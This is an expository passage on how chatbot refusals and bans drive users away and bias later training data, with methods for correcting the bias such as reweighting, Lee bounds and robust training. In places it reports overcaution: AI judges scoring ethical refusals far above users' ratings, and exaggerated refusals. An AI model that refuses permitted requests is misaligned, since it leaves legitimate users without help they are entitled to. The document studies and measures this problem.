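$$R_{\text{total}} = \sum_i \sum_j \beta_i\,\alpha_{ij}\,R_i(\theta_j)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is group $i$'s share of the population, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the fraction of the group that uses company $j$, and $R_i(\theta_j)$ is the average error the group gets from that company's model. The total falls when users move to a better service, and it falls or stays the same when a company retrains for the users it has. The market therefore moves towards a point where no small change would lower the total further.

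Dean and colleagues proved that in nearly every stable outcome, all members of a group use the same company's model. A group divided between two companies is usually unstable, because if a few more members join one company, its next model will suit the group slightly better and attract others. A divided group can be stable only if the companies' models are equally good for it and no other model would be better, and even then a tiny change in what the group needs would make it unstable. A "group" can also be a type of task, so one person might end up using one chatbot for homework and another for fiction.

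The total error never rises, but the market can get stuck far from the best arrangement. In an example adapted from one of theirs, users want different amounts of graphic detail in fiction, and each company must choose one level for all its users. Forty-five per cent want level 0, another 45% want level 1, and the remaining 10%, all novelists, want level 4. Each user's error is the square of the difference between the level they want and the level they get.

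| Market | Levels on offer | Average error | Novelists' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, and everyone stays | 0.85 | 1.33 | 9.9 |
| Two companies, poor outcome | 0 and 1.55 | 0.74 | 6.0 |
| Two companies, best outcome | 0.5 and 4 | 0.23 | 0 |

Both two-company outcomes are stable. In the poor one, the novelists share a company with the people who want level 1. Its model is too tame for the novelists, but they stay because the other company's is even tamer. Level 4 would serve them much better, but the company's other users outnumber them by more than four to one, so retraining for the average keeps the model at level 1.55.

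Competition therefore lowers total error but can leave some groups worse off, as it did when Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups and kept adding companies. Their proofs assume that each group's error is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the model's settings, which isn't true of large neural networks. A chatbot can also vary its level of detail from one user to another, so companies may have less need to specialise than the example suggests.

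A company that has specialised may not realise how badly its model would serve everyone else. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to users loyal to a particular company. They proved that when loyalty decides at least half of all choices, a company's model can fit its own users perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad for the whole population, even if a single model could have served everyone well.

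Another possible remedy is for a company to learn from its rivals' answers. In a simulation with census data from Alabama, five companies predicted whether people had jobs. One company's model was right for only about 60% of the whole population. It was then trained partly on rivals' predictions, with each person's prediction taken from the company that person would have preferred. Its accuracy rose to about 78%, within about one percentage point of a model trained on everyone. Roughly 50 copied answers produced most of the gain.

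A chatbot company could send battle-scene prompts to a rival's model and train on the replies. The company would learn how that model writes battles, but not what the novelists who switched to it thought of the replies. If the rival had weaker safeguards, the company might also train its own model on answers to requests it would have wanted that model to refuse.

### How separate audiences can pull models apart

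The best evidence that separate audiences can make real language models diverge concerns politics. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) describe a possible feedback loop in which people choose a model partly for political reasons, each model learns from its own users, and the resulting differences make people still more likely to choose for political reasons.

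A companion experiment provides evidence that political identity affects people's choice of model. In it, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one to use, with a reward for accuracy. Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, and Republicans were more likely to choose Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in the later, rewarded task. Seventy-one per cent of participants returned to a model they had already preferred.

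The gap can be much wider when people choose between bots with an obvious political slant. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 89% of liberals chose a left-leaning fact-checking bot, compared with about 36% of conservatives.

Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical open models on opposite feedback to find out what such audiences do to a model. Each model wrote eight answers to each of 500 political questions from American opinion surveys. For each question, fifty simulated users then preferred whichever answer had the most support in their party. One copy in each pair learned from an audience that was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other from the reverse. The training method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model using pairs of preferred and rejected answers,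 without a separate reward model.

The researchers asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. Averaged over five runs, the copies gave different answers to 40.9% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In every run, the answers from the copy with the mostly Democratic audience were, on average, more popular with Democrats. When the researchers removed an entire subject from training, such as economic policy, the two Qwen copies still gave different answers to about 40% of the questions about it. The effect on removed subjects was weaker and less consistent for the other two models.

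Some of this disagreement may be random, but the experiment couldn't measure how much because it never trained two copies separately on the same audience. The disagreement was also much lower with gentler training settings, at 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the researchers gradually replaced each copy's own audience with simulated users drawn from the whole survey population. This pooled the feedback and prevented most of the divergence.

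| Feedback from the common pool | Questions with different answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Each figure comes from a single run. In another part of the study, which used the same small model and the same number of simulated users without any pooling, the copies disagreed on 26.9% of questions instead of 31.9%. A difference of five points can evidently arise by chance, but the fall from 31.9% to 3.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

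Törnberg and colleagues joined the steps in a simulation of 5,000 users and four models. Users and models each have a political position between −1 and 1. In each round, users tend to choose a model close to their own position, and each model then moves towards its audience:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,(\bar f_t - z_t) - \lambda z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the model's position, $\bar f_t$ is the average feedback from its users, $\eta$ is how strongly the model responds to that feedback, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull back towards neutral. If the average feedback stays fixed at $\bar f$, the model settles at $\eta \bar f/(\eta+\lambda)$. With the main settings of $\eta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, average feedback of 0.32 takes the model to about 0.27. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.05 lowers that to 0.16.

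In the main simulation, small initial differences between the models grew, and their audiences separated too. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the feedback among the models or gave every model the same pooled feedback. But the main simulation set users' sensitivity to politics near the top of the range that the companion experiment supports. Across that range, the models drifted apart under some plausible settings but not others.

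None of this shows that refusals split the market. The experiment sorted audiences by politics and used synthetic feedback, and the researchers chose the 90/10 audiences as a stress test, not as an estimate of any real company's users. They also did not test whether people would notice the differences between the trained copies and switch because of them, which the spiral depends on.

The audience's effect on the model is the part of the experiment that most plausibly applies to refusals. In the earlier invented example, refusals won 60% of the votes from one group and 20% from the novelist's group. If 90% of a company's raters come from the first group, refusals win 56% of its votes. At a rival with the opposite mix, refusals win 24%. Given the same pair of replies, the first company's reward model would then score the refusal higher, and the rival's would score the answer higher. If both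 companies used feedback pooled equally from the two groups, refusals would win 40% of the votes at each, and both reward models would score the answer higher.

One company could also keep both groups by adapting its chatbot to each user. When Törnberg and colleagues gave the models each user's party during training, Mistral later gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19% to 24% of questions, compared with 3% to 4% for Qwen. These figures come from one run per model. A chatbot that recognised novelists in this way might keep them, but other users could falsely claim to be novelists.

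### Whether moving elsewhere is good or bad

Legitimate users may be better off with a choice of specialised models than with chatbots that all behave alike. A novelist who writes violent fiction can switch to a model that has learned from similar writers, and people who don't want gore can use a stricter one. If so, the attrition figures of the company the novelist left overstate the harm to the novelist, but not the company's loss of training data.

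Harmful requests are different, because Dean and colleagues' measure of error would count a useful answer to someone planning an attack as an improvement. Suppose a company's chatbot used to give harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests. It bans the people responsible, and some of them repeat their requests to a rival that answers 40%. If $m$ is the share who do so, the ban reduces the total number of harmful answers only if:

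$$m \times 0.40 < 0.10$$

The ban helps if fewer than a quarter of the banned users move to the rival model. If 20% move, 100 requests lead to eight harmful answers, compared with ten without the ban. If 40% move, they lead to 16. In both cases, the company would see harmful answers fall to zero in its own logs. It could estimate how often the rival gives harmful answers by sending both models the same test prompts, as *RefusalBench* did, but the share of banned users who move is much harder to measure.

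If users who make harmful requests moved to a company with weaker safeguards, that company would collect their newest attempts to disguise those requests. It might have little interest in using them to build a safety classifier. If it trained its chatbot on these users' ratings instead, the chatbot could become still more willing to help them. Meanwhile, the stricter company would have fewer examples of the new disguises to train its own classifier on.

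Both outcomes could occur at the same rival, since a permissive chatbot will attract novelists as well as people who describe real plans as fiction. None of these studies followed refused users from one service to another, so the balance is unknown, though it probably depends on the subject. In fiction, a bad answer seldom does much damage, and the benefits of choice are likely to be larger. On subjects such as biological weapons, a single harmful answer could be disastrous, and one company's refusal gives little protection if another's model will answer. This is a good argument for common minimum standards on a few very dangerous subjects, which would affect competition much less than a uniform policy on all risky requests.

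## Correcting the data and choosing interventions

A company whose training data contain too few novelists can correct the data or change the intervention so that fewer novelists leave. To correct the data, it can give more weight to conversations with the novelists who remain. If none remain, it needs data from another source. If it can't learn what the missing novelists think, it can still work out how far their views could change its conclusions.

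### When some of the group remain

On the invented platform with 1,000 users, a sensitive-topic user had a 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21 chance of staying, consenting and passing the filters. Each one who got through therefore stands for 1/0.21, or about 4.8, of the original sensitive-topic users. An ordinary user had a 0.62 chance, so each one who got through stands for about 1.6 of the original ordinary users. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. Metten, Costet and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse probability weighting to handle attrition in cohort studies*, describe it as "the respondents carry the weight of the non-respondents".

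A company that knows a group's share of the data, and the share it wants, can simply divide the second by the first. Repeated retraining cut the sensitive-topic share of another invented platform from 9.1% to 3.2%. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 conversations has the same split:

| | Conversations | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive-topic users | 323 | 2.8 | 909 |
| Ordinary users | 9,677 | 0.94 | 9,091 |

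Unequal weights make an average less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted conversations that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{11{,}105} \approx 9{,}005$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of conversation $i$. The loss of about a tenth of the sample's value is a figure for the whole dataset, and it understates the problem for sensitive-topic users, because everything the company knows about them still comes from 323 conversations. If those users approved of 40% of the replies, the margin of error would be about 5.3 percentage points with or without the weights. With 909 real conversations, it would be 3.2 points.

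Most companies store far more conversations than they train on, so they can often use stratified sampling instead, as Meta does when it limits each character's share. If 3.2% of a million stored conversations are from sensitive-topic users, the company has 32,000 to choose from. It can draw 909 different ones rather than count 323 of them nearly three times each.

A company that pays people to review conversations should sample extra conversations from groups whose ratings vary a lot. If sensitive-topic users approve of 40% of replies and everyone else approves of 90%, the company gets the most precise estimate of overall approval by taking about 14% of the reviewed conversations from the first group. It then weights the ratings so that this group still counts for 9.1% of the average.

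Weighting doesn't always help. Metten and colleagues simulated health studies in which about 40% of 1,000 participants dropped out. In all nine patterns of dropout, weighting left the bias about the same and made the estimates slightly less precise. But they were estimating how an exposure relates to an outcome, in an analysis that already adjusted for the main differences between people. Weighting is more useful for an average such as an approval rate, which depends directly on the mix of users. For a flexible reward model, the benefit is probably somewhere in between. If the model can recognise a novelist's prompt, its scores for battle scenes will depend mostly on novelists' ratings, even without extra weight on them.

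Weighting does much worse when people's opinions affect whether they respond. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated this in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, using 20,000 chatbot replies that GPT-4 had already scored. By GPT-4's scores, 62.5% of the replies were good, and they tested whether sparse thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could recover that figure.

| How users decided whether to rate | Error of the raw average | Error after weighting by topic |
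|---|---|---|
| Depended only on the topic | 2.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Dissatisfied users up to 10 times as likely to rate | 36 points | 25 points |

Weighting by topic can't correct the second case, because dissatisfied users are over-represented within every topic. Morandi and Viswanathan reduced the error to about 8 points by adding assumptions about how often satisfied users rate and how much more often dissatisfied ones do. But they assumed that satisfied users rate about 7% of replies, which is exactly the middle of the range built into their simulation. A real company wouldn't know this number, because its dashboard counts the thumbs-up that arrive but not the satisfied users who stayed silent. It could find out by asking a random sample of users for a rating and following up with those who don't answer.

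Their software also discarded nearly half the replies because the prompts didn't fit any common topic. Replies about medieval sieges might well be among them, so a company should review what its own software discards before it relies on the weights.

Missing feedback causes a similar problem when a company learns from actions such as copying a reply. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that people copy useful factual answers but rarely copy open-ended conversation, even when they enjoy it. For each reply, their method estimates the probability that the user liked it and the probability that this kind of reply prompts users to act. The correction is unbiased only if both estimates are right, and the logs record only how often users act, which is the product of the two. If users copy 20% of battle scenes, they may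 like 40% and copy half of those, or like 80% and copy a quarter of those.

### When nobody from the group is left

If a kind of request has no chance of reaching the data, weighting can't correct for its absence, because its weight would be one divided by zero. Weighting becomes unreliable well before the chance falls to zero. In *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization*, a study of patients tested for respiratory viruses, doctors had ordered certain blood tests for only some patients. For one of these tests, 4,608 records had an effective sample size of 1,363, and the largest weight was almost 36. Weighting raised the estimated positivity rate from 8.0% to 11.1%, and capping the extreme weights lowered it to 8.6%. When a routine choice about caps removes most of a correction, the data contain too little information to determine the right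 estimate.

If a chatbot company gave a remaining novelist's data a weight of 36, that one person would represent 36 novelists. That person may be unusual, since the others left, and Hillel and colleagues showed that even one user's votes can change a model. When a weight is this large, the company should look for new data, though each of the main sources has its own bias.

| Source | What it can supply | Main bias |
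|---|---|---|
| A recruited panel of former users or working novelists | Real needs and tastes | People who agree to take part may differ from those who don't |
| Commissioned annotation | Ratings on any subject the company chooses | Annotators imagine the need and don't leave when the chatbot disappoints them |
| Logs from before the intervention | Real requests from people who later left | Old requests, and ratings of an old model's replies |
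| Synthetic prompts | Many variations at low cost | A model's idea of what novelists ask |

Kalra makes the same criticism of earlier social media experiments, which people had to opt into. Paying the panel well and recruiting some members through writers' groups instead of the company's mailing list should reduce the bias but won't remove it.

Old logs are most useful for their prompts. The company can have its current model answer last year's requests and ask the panel to rate the new replies, so that it doesn't rely on ratings of a model that no longer exists. It can also use the old prompts as examples for generating synthetic ones. If it uses prompts from current logs instead, the synthetic prompts will lack the same kinds of requests that those logs lack.

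Using another language model to judge the replies is cheap, but AI judges rate refusals more highly than people do. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had two models judge Chatbot Arena comparisons that users had already judged. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons when users were the judges, 31% when GPT-4o was and 27% when Llama 3 70B was.

Part of this difference arises because the AI judges declared far fewer ties. Without the ties, the figures are:

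| Share of decided comparisons won | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusals | 26% | 31% | 27% |

The gap remains large for ethical refusals and nearly disappears for technical ones, so the judges weren't simply more lenient toward unhelpful replies. Pasch suggests that safety training leads models to treat an ethical refusal as a sign of good behaviour.

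A company that replaced its lost novelists with such a judge could make its next model stricter, the opposite of what it intended. It should have the judge and a human panel rate the same few hundred pairs, including many refusals, and measure how much their ratings differ. Both of Pasch's judges are old models, so a newer one may do better or worse. A judge's leniency towards refusals matters less if it applies a written policy than if it predicts whether a novelist would like a scene.

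### When the leavers' views are unknown

Sometimes a company can't replace the missing data and has to report a range. Suppose it wants to know whether a new wording for its refusals makes people more satisfied. It randomly assigns ten users to the new wording and ten to the old, and a month later asks everyone still active to rate the chatbot from 1 to 10.

All ten users given the new wording remain. Their ratings are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, an average of 6. Only eight users given the old wording remain, and their average is 5.5. The half-point difference is not a fair measure of how the new wording affected satisfaction, because two of the ten users in the first group would probably have left under the old wording, and nobody knows which two.

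The economist David Lee developed a way to handle this in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008), which estimated how a job training programme affected wages when only people with jobs had a wage to measure. Lee's bounds compare only the people who would have stayed in either case. The share to remove from the group with more people left is:

$$\text{share to remove} = \frac{\text{higher staying rate} - \text{lower staying rate}}{\text{higher staying rate}} = \frac{1.0-0.8}{1.0} = 20\%$$

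That is two people out of ten. If they were the least satisfied, removing the 2 and the 3 raises the average to 6.9, and the new wording gains 1.4 points. If they were the most satisfied, removing the 9 and the 10 lowers the average to 5.1, and the new wording loses 0.4. The honest answer is therefore a range from −0.4 to +1.4, before any allowance for chance. The new wording may well help the people who stay, but these data don't prove it. (It also kept two more users, which is a benefit of its own.)

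*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, shows how much these bounds can differ. For one task, the estimated effect was −4.96, with bounds from −7.01 to −3.34, so it was negative across the whole range. For another, the estimate was +0.77, but the bounds ran from −1.58 to +1.90, so the direction was uncertain. The researchers had to remove 24% of the comparison group in the first case and 29% in the second. Kalra's bounds were much tighter because few people had left.

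The method assumes monotonicity, meaning that the new wording drives away nobody who would have stayed under the old one. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, notes that this assumption is sometimes doubtful and that even when it holds, many people find the bounds too wide to be informative. The assumption could easily fail for refusals, because a longer explanation might persuade a novelist to stay but drive away someone who felt lectured.

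Lee's bounds also don't cover the opinions of people who left, so a company that wants to know what share of its original users would approve of the current model needs a different range. Suppose 850 of 1,000 users remain and 80% of them, or 680 people, approve. The share of all original users who would approve is then between 68%, if none of the 150 who left would approve, and 83%, if all of them would.

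Such extremes are unlikely, so researchers sometimes use milder ones. *Severe neonatal complications and long-term health-related quality of life*, a study of children born very early, filled in missing scores with the 10th and 90th percentiles of the observed scores. A chatbot company might assume that between 20% and 60% of the users who left would approve, which narrows the range to 71% to 77%. It should state that assumption next to the result.

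Contacting users who left narrows the range without guessing, so a few dozen interviews can be more useful than a complicated statistical model. If the company reaches 60 of the 150 and 12 of them approve, only 90 opinions are still unknown, and the range becomes 69% to 78%.

### Training for the worst-served users

All of these corrections require the company to know who belongs to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a training method, distributionally robust optimisation, that doesn't require this. The company chooses the size of the smallest group it wants to protect, for example 10% of users. Training then tries to lower the model's error on the hardest mix of examples that a group of that size could have.

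In practice, this means ignoring examples on which the model already does well and giving extra weight to the ones it gets most wrong. For a given cut-off $\eta$, training minimises:

$$\text{average of } \max(\ell - \eta,\ 0)^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's error on one example. With a cut-off of 0.5, errors of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 contribute 0, 0.01 and 0.16. Ordinary training would count them as 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, so the worst example matters far more than the others with the cut-off. A group that the model serves badly has many high-error examples, so training improves the model for that group without anyone labelling its members.

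In the simulation with two clusters of points, the method kept accuracy at about 80% for the cluster that collapsed under ordinary training. Even when a cluster supplied only 1% of the data, accuracy for it was 75%.

In the autocomplete test, robust training raised the median satisfaction of people copying African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. It only slightly lowered satisfaction and projected retention among those copying Standard American English. Oddly, the minority group was then more satisfied than the majority. The workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than with common words, a preference the model's measure of error didn't reflect.

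The main objection is that a model can have a large error on an example because the example is wrong. A reward model's largest errors come from comparisons in which someone preferred the reply it scored much lower. As with filters based on disagreement, these comparisons may come from the novelist or from someone who deliberately rewards dangerous text. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged that an adversary could create a group that looked like a minority.

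Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed in *DORO* that even ordinary noise can undermine robust training. On about 5,000 criminal records used to predict reoffending, robust training gave lower and less stable accuracy than ordinary training, including for the worst-served group. When the researchers removed the 1,000 records that were hardest to fit, robust training became stable and accurate. When they then reversed 20% of the labels, ordinary training performed slightly worse and robust training performed much worse.

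Their remedy is to discard a small fraction of the examples with the largest errors at each step and apply robust training to the rest. This improved accuracy and stability on three datasets, but the discarded fraction has to be at least as large as the true share of bad examples. Suppose a company discards 5% of its ratings and novelists supply 3.2%. If the model predicts the novelists' ratings worst, the company will discard all of them.

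*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies robust training to language models' preference data, again without group labels. A chatbot company could try this after removing ratings that reviewers judged dishonest. It would be safer to start by having people read a sample of the comparisons with the largest errors. They could usually tell a novelist from a saboteur, which isn't possible from the error alone. Robust training also doesn't help people who have left entirely, because it can only give more weight to examples in the data.

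### Deciding who the data should represent

Every weight depends on a target, and no statistical method can choose it. Restoring sensitive-topic users to 9.1% assumes that everyone who used the platform before the intervention should count. But the company meant to remove users who were asking for real instructions for violence, and some of the earlier users may have been doing that.

Suppose reviewers find that 20 of the original 100 sensitive-topic users made harmful requests. The other 80 were people like the novelist, and 30 of them remain alongside the 1,000 ordinary users. Without the harmful users, the target share is 80 out of 1,080, or 7.4%, and the current share is 30 out of 1,030, or 2.9%. The right weight is the target share divided by the current share, or about 2.5. More importantly, this weight now applies only to the 30 remaining users like the novelist, because weighting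 the whole group would also have given extra influence to any harmful users who remained.

The population before the intervention may also be the wrong target. An earlier, stricter policy may already have driven novelists away, or lax rules may have attracted people the company never wanted. Minors who left because of an age limit don't belong in the target just because they once used the chatbot.

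A company will need different targets for different uses of the data:

| Use | What the data should represent | Data from people removed for good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Everyone the company wants to serve, including acceptable users who left | Leave out |
| Refusal boundaries | Acceptable and unacceptable requests that are hard to tell apart | Use some requests, with reviewers' labels in place of the users' ratings |
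| Abuse detection | Every known kind of harmful request, plus ordinary conversations | Keep where policy and law allow, with reviewers' labels |

A representative mix makes sense for training helpfulness, because the aim is to please the people the chatbot serves. It would waste most of the data for refusal boundaries, though, since most requests, such as those for recipes, are nowhere near the boundary. The company needs pairs of similar requests on either side of it, such as a novelist's request for a siege scene and a request for a real attack plan presented as fiction. *XSTest*, one of the datasets in *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), matches safe and unsafe prompts in this way to find exaggerated refusals. Reviewers should label the pairs according to the company's policy, because the boundary should not depend on whether novelists or people planning violence have more votes.

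For abuse detection, harmful conversations should be far more common in the training data than on the platform, or the classifier will have too few examples to learn from. The test data should also include a sample in which harmful conversations are as common as they are on the platform. Otherwise the company can't tell how many of its flags will be for innocent people.

These choices are partly moral and commercial, so someone responsible for the product should make them and write them down before the analysts calculate any weights. If analysts choose the target afterwards, they can easily settle on one that makes the intervention look harmless.

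### Testing an intervention before everyone gets it

Correcting the data is harder than measuring an intervention properly from the start. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to stop describing injuries in detail. It can apply the new rule to a randomly chosen tenth of its users for three months and then to everyone. The other nine-tenths see the same news and can switch to the same rival products, so any large difference in how many users leave or what they talk about is probably due to the rule.

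A staged rollout also lets a company approximate a model it usually lacks, one trained on the data it would have had without the intervention. The company can draw equal numbers of people from the restricted and unrestricted groups, including those who later left, train one reward model on each group's ratings, and compare how the two models score refusals. To see how much difference arises by chance, it can split the unrestricted users in two and repeat the comparison.

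A three-month experiment is too short to show the full effect, because a group of users can keep shrinking for more than a year. Users who aren't subject to the rule may also hear about it and leave early. And if a rule prevents serious harm, the company shouldn't withhold it from most users to run an experiment.

The company can still randomise the wording of refusals in that case, as long as the wording doesn't affect which requests it refuses. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified 3,200 replies to users' queries and found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds, which puts the blame on the user. People also tend to dislike unexplained denials, so the company could compare its current wording with one that explains the service's limits without criticising the request, and another that also suggests something the chatbot can do. Partial compliance needs a separate test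 because it changes what the user receives.

A company comparing refusal messages should show each user only one wording throughout. If 20% of refused users normally write again and a better wording would raise this to 23%, the company needs about 2,900 users per wording for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should count jailbreak attempts separately, since an explanation that keeps novelists using the chatbot might also help other people get round the rule. The most useful outcome to measure is whether legitimate users are still active months later.

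### Appeals, consent and privacy

Appeals bring back some wrongly banned users but don't show how often a company bans users by mistake, so the company should also have reviewers check a random sample of bans. If they found 30 mistakes in 1,000 bans, a company that had banned 10 million accounts would have wrongly banned about 300,000, give or take 100,000. It could then look for what the mistakes had in common, such as fiction or medical questions, and contact similar users without waiting for them to complain. With their permission, it could also return their earlier conversations to the helpfulness data.

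Some users may want a decision from outside the company. *You Are Orthos* (Gradoni and Magnini, 2026) explains that Article 21 of the European Union's Digital Services Act provides for certified bodies that settle content moderation disputes out of court. The article may or may not cover bans from a private chatbot, but a chatbot company could voluntarily set up a similar independent review.

Keeping the conversations of everyone who leaves would make many of these corrections easier, but it would often be wrong. Someone who left because they didn't trust the company would reasonably object if it trained its next model on their unpublished novel. The company should use a former user's conversations only if that person agreed to that use and hasn't withdrawn their agreement. It should also respect deletion requests and its own limits on how long it keeps data.

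Much of the work doesn't need individual conversations. Weighting by group requires only the number of people in each group before and after the change. A company can keep those totals if each group is too large for anyone to identify a member. It can also ask users in advance whether it may contact them if they leave. People on a paid panel can give separate consent for their ratings and drafts. Data from banned accounts need stricter controls, such as limited access and a fixed deletion date.

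### What to measure before and after a change

A general alarm for changes in traffic may miss the loss of a small group. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest recalculating the topics when the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of change in the topics' shares, exceeds 0.05. They did not test this threshold on real traffic. If sensitive-topic conversations fell from 9.1% to 3.2% and nothing else changed, the divergence would be only about 0.01, and it would stay below 0.05 even if those conversations disappeared. A company should therefore track each group it cares about separately.

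Before the change, record:

- The target population for each use of the data, and who chose it.
- Each group's size, monthly retention and usual gap between visits, based on behaviour before any announcement.
- Each group's pass rate at every stage between opening an account and reaching the training set.
- Over-refusals on a fixed set of prompts, labelled by reviewers, with some from every group.
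- The current reward model's scores for a fixed set of refusals and answers.
- Which users have agreed to let the company contact them if they leave.

After one month, three months and a year, record:

- The same retention and pass rates, for the affected users and a comparison group.
- What returning users ask about, and how many have stopped raising a sensitive topic.
- Retries, jailbreak attempts and complaints after refusals, counted by user as well as by message.
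- The number of real conversations behind each group's weight, and the largest weight.
- The share of a random sample of bans and refusals that reviewers judge mistaken.
- Interviews with a random sample of leavers, including which other chatbots they now use.
- The next model's over-refusals and reward scores on the same fixed sets.
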